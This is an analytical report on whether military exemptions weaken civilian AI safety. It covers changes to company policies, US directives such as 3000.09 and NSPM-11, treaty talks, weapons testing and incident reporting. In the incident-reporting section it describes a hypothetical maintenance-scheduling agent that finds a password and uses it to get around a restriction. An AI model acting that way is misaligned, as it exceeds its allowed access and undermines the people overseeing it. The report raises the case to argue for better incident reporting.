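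In AI, the closest example of a standard spreading from military to civilian use is a contract term. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for civilian agencies, proposed requiring AI suppliers to let the government use their models for any lawful purpose. The Department of War had demanded a closely similar term from Anthropic. The proposal shows that a military demand can move into civilian government, but it concerned how officials may use a model. It did not lower the standard for testing models or apply to the chatbots the public uses.

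Khlaaf and West's prediction remains a conjecture, but it could still come true. Aviation and nuclear power had established civilian regulators that could resist a lower standard, whereas most AI safety norms are voluntary.

Military AI could harm civilians directly, because software can spread easily from military networks to civilian ones. In 2017, criminals and spies used a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and lost control of. North Korean hackers built it into the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England, including hospital trusts. The tool exploited a flaw in Microsoft software that the agency had kept secret for its own use. A civilian researcher would normally have been expected to report the flaw to Microsoft.

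A military model could cause similar harm if someone stole a version that refuses few requests, or if an agent damaged civilian computers during a cyber operation. There is no public case of either. The WannaCry attack makes such harm more plausible, but it can't show how likely the harm is.

### What the AI companies changed

Four leading developers have relaxed their rules on military use since 2024. Such a change is evidence that military exemptions make civilians less safe only if military demand caused it and it also weakened protection in civilian products.

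When OpenAI rewrote its usage policies in January 2024, it removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept a general ban on using its services to harm people or develop weapons. OpenAI said that it wanted clearer rules and that the old ban got in the way of useful national security work, such as a cybersecurity project with the Pentagon's research agency, so military demand was at least part of the reason. The new policy applied to every customer, which meant that private consultants as well as armies could now use ChatGPT for some military planning. But the change did not require the model to answer more dangerous questions from the public, so it shows that OpenAI permitted more uses without showing that it weakened protections.

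Meta made a narrower change in November 2024, when it allowed US defence and security agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models. The standard Llama licence still forbade military use by everyone else. The decision came a few days after reports that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older Llama model, and Meta presented it as a way to help the United States and its allies compete with China. The models and safeguards for civilian users did not change. Even without the exemption, anyone could retrain a model to refuse less, because Meta publishes the weights.

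Google's revision went further. In February 2025 it dropped a list of applications it had promised not to pursue, which included weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and technology likely to cause overall harm. The promise about overall harm had covered civilian products too. Google replaced the list with broader commitments to human oversight, testing and respect for human rights. Its leaders cited competition for AI leadership and argued that companies and democratic governments should cooperate on national security.

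Of the four cases, this one best supports the claim that military interests weaken promises to civilians. Google's public promises became vaguer, but the old promise about overall harm may not have prevented much, since it let Google proceed if it thought the benefits were much greater than the risks. Google also kept its rules against dangerous uses of its consumer AI, and on the same day it published a stronger version of its framework for testing and securing frontier models, with some more detailed safety procedures.

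Anthropic kept its military exceptions separate from the policy and models that apply to its other customers. In June 2024 it announced that it could adjust its usage policy for selected government agencies, while the public policy stayed in force for everyone else. Claude Gov, which refuses less often, is also a separate version, and no published evidence shows that Anthropic trained commercial Claude to refuse less as a result.

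A later change at Anthropic did affect everyone. In February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that describes how it manages severe risks from its models. It dropped a commitment to stop training more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic attributed the change to competition and the absence of regulation, arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little if less careful rivals continued. Although it announced the revision on the day Amodei met Hegseth, it probably wasn't trying to please the Department of War, because in the same week it refused to give up the two limits that the department had demanded it drop.

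Commercial competition alone can therefore explain the clearest loss of a civilian commitment. The other changes mainly widened what governments could do. This evidence doesn't rule out harm to civilians, because companies rarely publish enough to show how their training has changed. Researchers could test for such harm by giving a developer's commercial models the same dangerous requests before and after it signs a military contract. If the models began to refuse less, and the developer could not show that they had become better at recognising harmless requests, the claim that military exemptions make civilians less safe would have much better support.

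### When security officials add checks

Security agencies can also make a government stricter with civilian AI. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The government wanted early access for national security, but companies meant to sell the models to everyone. If officials found a dangerous capability in that time, their finding could lead to better safeguards for civilians as well as soldiers.

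The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October 2026 Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system. That description is fair if companies expect the government to block their models when they don't cooperate.

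The administration that wanted fewer limits on its own use of AI imposed more control on civilian releases, which is the opposite of what critics of military exemptions fear. That control doesn't necessarily make civilians safer, because officials interested in cyberattacks and biological weapons may not check whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice. Anthropic was also in court against the government when it had to withdraw its models, so outsiders could reasonably wonder whether safety was the government's only motive.

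In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. The public cannot tell how much protection the checks provide without knowing what officials test for and what would make them block a model. A civilian regulator could require the same early access and publish its criteria, while keeping the details of dangerous capabilities secret.

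## Whether military rules fill the gap

Armed forces have demanding rules for weapons, some stricter than anything in civilian AI law, but most of those rules do not apply when a soldier uses a general-purpose model to summarise intelligence, plan a convoy or write software. Broader policies cover such work, but they tend to be vague or voluntary, and the United States withdrew its most detailed one in June 2026. The EU's legislators left military AI largely to international law, which mainly governs the use of force.

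### What the weapons rules require

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. A review might conclude that a drone cannot tell soldiers from civilians in a town and that forces may therefore use it only at sea.

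Article 36 sets no testing method and no limit on how often a weapon may fail. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results, and only a minority are known to conduct these reviews systematically. Lawyers also disagree about whether software that only advises a commander is a "means or method of warfare". A model that ranks targets might qualify, unlike one that drafts emails.

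The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It permits autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The military must test these weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request instructions from the operator.

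The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. The officials must review a weapon again if engineers substantially change its algorithms, intended targets or operating environment. The EU AI Act, by contrast, lets developers release frontier models without prior approval. The military directive exempts some weapons from senior review, including those that attack only targets an operator has selected, but the military must still test them. Experts told Breaking Defense that the directive's 2023 revision made the process clearer without adding major new limits.

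The directive may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

The 90-day deadline is harder to defend. US Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth whether the department had properly analysed how faster approval could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He worried that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident in order to get American forces expelled from the host country. The deadline fell on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department met it.

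Congress could make the rules more durable, since a secretary can rewrite a directive but not a statute. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports a first step toward such a statute.

### Where a weapon begins

Directive 3000.09 excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon system. These exclusions cover most of what a general-purpose model does for a military.

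Suppose one model finds vehicles in satellite images, another ranks them by importance, and an officer approves a strike on the top-ranked vehicle. The missile is a weapon, but it needs no senior review because a person selected the target. The software that ranked the vehicle first may count only as an intelligence tool, although it did much of the selecting.

CSIS argues that the military should treat the software connecting these steps, which together are often called a kill chain, as a weapon system in its own right. The directive's tests would then apply to the models that most affect who gets killed. Officials would have trouble deciding where the system ends, because the same image-analysis model may also map floods, but they could start with any tool that produces a list of targets. Gallego raised a similar concern when he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused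 by recommendations from AI decision-support systems.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for smaller changes. It says that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "agentic warfare", and that this can lead to dangerous oversights. Clearer definitions would help officials apply the directive to weapons, but they would not extend it to an agent that breaks into an enemy's computer network. The law of armed conflict and mostly secret government policies still apply to such an operation, but the directive's testing rules do not.

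### Policies for everything else

In October 2024, the United States issued a framework for AI use across its national security agencies, alongside President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25. It banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or removing human control from a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and keep monitoring it. Senior AI officials could waive these requirements.

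NSPM-11 rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. Agencies may have kept some of the old procedures in their own policies, but the presidential order behind them is no longer in force.

Besides deregulating, the new memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, and it gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for AI in national security systems. That policy should be consistent with Memorandum M-25-21, the rules for civilian agencies, "to the extent appropriate". M-25-21 excludes national security systems, but the White House evidently thinks much of it could work for them, which undermines the argument that civilian rules are inherently unsuitable for armed forces. It is unclear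 whether officials have issued the policy, and the qualifier would let them leave out a great deal.

The department also writes rules for particular kinds of work. Guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). In October the department announced a trial of AI to help manage classified and sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). A mistake there could reveal a secret or keep a harmless document hidden for decades. Such work needs its own rules because people wouldn't consider the software a weapon.

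Some allies have broader policies. NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021, including lawfulness, reliability and the ability to switch a system off, but each member decides how to apply them. Britain's Ministry of Defence went further in 2024 with a directive called JSP 936, which covers AI throughout defence, including office software as well as drones. It requires teams to assess a system's risks and makes named senior officers responsible for them. However, it is an internal rule that the ministry itself enforces.

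### International commitments

The broadest international text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. It covers decision-support software and even payroll and recruitment systems. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing states promise to test military AI rigorously, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and keep the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, and nobody checks whether states comply.

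A series of summits on responsible military AI has produced similar texts. About 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at the 2024 summit in Seoul (Romansky 2025, *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*), but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration. Britain, France, Germany and South Korea signed, but the United States and China did not. The declaration contained little that the United States had not already promised in 2023, so a change of government in Washington probably explains its refusal better than the wording does.

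Many states that want to act lack the means. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises five regional consultations held before the A Coruña summit. Participants wanted to move from principles to practical tools, but many had limited technical expertise, data and infrastructure. Even if a ministry has endorsed principles, it has to trust its supplier when it cannot test a model itself.

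The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024 and a second a year later. The first affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI and asked states for their views. The second arranged further discussions in Geneva. Both cover more than weapons, but neither is legally binding.

#### The Geneva decision

The negotiations closest to producing a treaty concern only autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and whose members decide by consensus. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in a UN committee to begin negotiations on an agreement, and nine abstained. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

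Three weeks later, the convention's members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account of the final night. A proposal for a binding protocol had majority support earlier in the week. Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and reportedly also to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 a.m. neither the word nor the phrase was in the text. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for stronger international law, but the Associated Press article *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the outcome similarly.

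The result was no surprise, since diplomats had told Reuters in September that they doubted an agreement was possible (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). Løvold reports that the United States and Russia had already made clear that they preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations and voluntary guidelines to a protocol.

The advantage of consensus is that a weaker text accepted by the United States and Russia might at least influence two of the armed forces most likely to use these weapons, whereas a strict treaty without those countries would not bind them. But they have not accepted any limit yet, and either can block one in 2028. Even a binding protocol would probably cover only autonomous weapons, and not a general-purpose model that writes intelligence summaries.

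### Testing before release

Military testing can be much stricter than the testing AI developers do. The US standard MIL-STD-882E, which Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomous weapons, requires engineers to list the ways a system could cause an accident and rate each by severity and likelihood. The worse the rating, the more senior the official who must accept the risk. Engineers can rarely calculate how often software will fail, so the standard specifies how thoroughly they must design and test it based on how much damage it could do and how much control it has.

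This approach has two weaknesses for a general-purpose model. It gives less scrutiny to software that only informs a person than to software that acts alone. That is reasonable if the person has time to check the software's advice, but not if an officer has 30 seconds to approve a target. The standard is also about accidents, so it would not prompt anyone to test whether an office assistant will help a malicious user make a pathogen.

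A more basic problem is that military testing is designed for systems with a known purpose. The department's ethical principles for AI, which Directive 3000.09 reproduces, call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within those uses. A model that identifies mines in sonar images has such a use, but a chatbot on a portal with more than a million users does not. The department could define and test a few important uses, but its staff would think of many others. For dangers that exist in any use, such as help with biological weapons, armed forces rely largely on tests the developer runs for its civilian release, so civilian norms protect the armed forces too.

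Defenders of separate military rules can reasonably say that critics don't know how good classified testing is. Officials can test a model on real intelligence and against an enemy's actual jamming methods, which no civilian laboratory can do. They may also have rejected systems without anyone outside hearing about it. NSPM-11 ordered standard testing methods for national security AI within 120 days, so the process may be getting more rigorous. But secrecy makes it hard to prove whether the testing is good or bad. The Navy's reactor programme and the Army's helicopter brigade were both largely responsible for their own safety, but only the Navy's programme managed it well.

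### Limits on dangerous use

Military users face more legal limits than most civilians do. The law of armed conflict governs their attacks, treaties prohibit them from using biological and chemical weapons, and soldiers who break these rules can go to prison. Those limits apply to the user, but no military rule clearly requires the model to refuse an illegal request. Developers train civilian models to refuse such requests because some users will break the law.

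Armed forces have such users too. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, though a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove this. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had a security clearance and access to the pathogen, and probably didn't need a chatbot. But the case still shows that vetting users is not a complete safeguard, especially on a portal for millions of people.

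NSPM-11 forbids national security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which was already forbidden. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only pays lip service to civil liberties. That is a fair criticism of this clause, because it does not restrict the lawful purchase of Americans' data, which worried Amodei. The 2024 framework's prohibitions were narrow, but they forbade some conduct that was otherwise legal.

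The memorandum could also weaken limits that a developer enforces itself. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. Read broadly, this could rule out the filters that OpenAI says it runs on its classified deployment, since a filter that blocks a request prevents a use. Read narrowly, it only stops a company from acting without the government's consent, so the filters could stay if officials agreed to them. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. A cautious supplier might therefore remove a filter without first checking how an agency interprets the rule.

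### Incident reporting

US forces must investigate serious accidents, and service members must report possible violations of the law of war. Defence contractors must report cyber incidents that affect sensitive military information within 72 hours. These rules cover many of the worst possible AI incidents, but they apply because of the damage, the crime or the break-in, rather than because of what the model did.

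Suppose an agent that schedules aircraft maintenance finds a password in a shared folder and uses it to get around a restriction. Nobody is hurt, no outsider has broken in, and the schedule is correct. The developer would still want to know, because the agent may do the same on a more important network. Civilian law might not require a report either, but developers have voluntarily published such cases. They cannot do that if the incident happens on a classified network and they never hear of it.

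NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" to include technical malfunctions and attacks, but none of its public orders uses the term. The drafters may have meant it for the classified annex. If so, the annex could require agencies to deal with incidents, but outsiders could not read that requirement, and it would not necessarily include telling the developer.

| Norm | Weapons | Other military uses of a general-purpose model |
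|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Legal review, realistic trials and, for most autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials | The developer's own tests and the department's evaluations, with no fixed public standard |
| Limits on dangerous use | The law of armed conflict and the directive's requirement of human judgment | General law, plus whatever limits the contract contains |
| Incident reporting | Investigations of accidents and possible war crimes | Reports of some cyber incidents, but no clear public duty to report a model's behaviour |

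### What armed forces could publish

Armed forces have good reasons to hide how a particular system fails, but much other information is less sensitive. Romansky suggests borrowing from Cold War confidence-building measures, in which rivals voluntarily notified each other of major military activities and shared information about them. She also recommends an oversight body that would collect information but not issue orders.

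The department could publish its testing methods without the results. NSPM-11 allows for publication "where appropriate". The department could also say which official must approve a model for each broad kind of work, and how many systems those officials approved, rejected or exempted each year. Congress has required annual reports on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys, so officials already collect some of these figures.

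The US armed services set another precedent by publishing how many serious aircraft accidents they have each year without describing secret missions. They could do the same for AI incidents, sorted by severity and type of work, and privately send the developer enough detail to fix the model. An enemy would learn little from hearing that AI office assistants had 40 serious malfunctions in a year, but a hospital using a version of the same model might want to ask its supplier about them.
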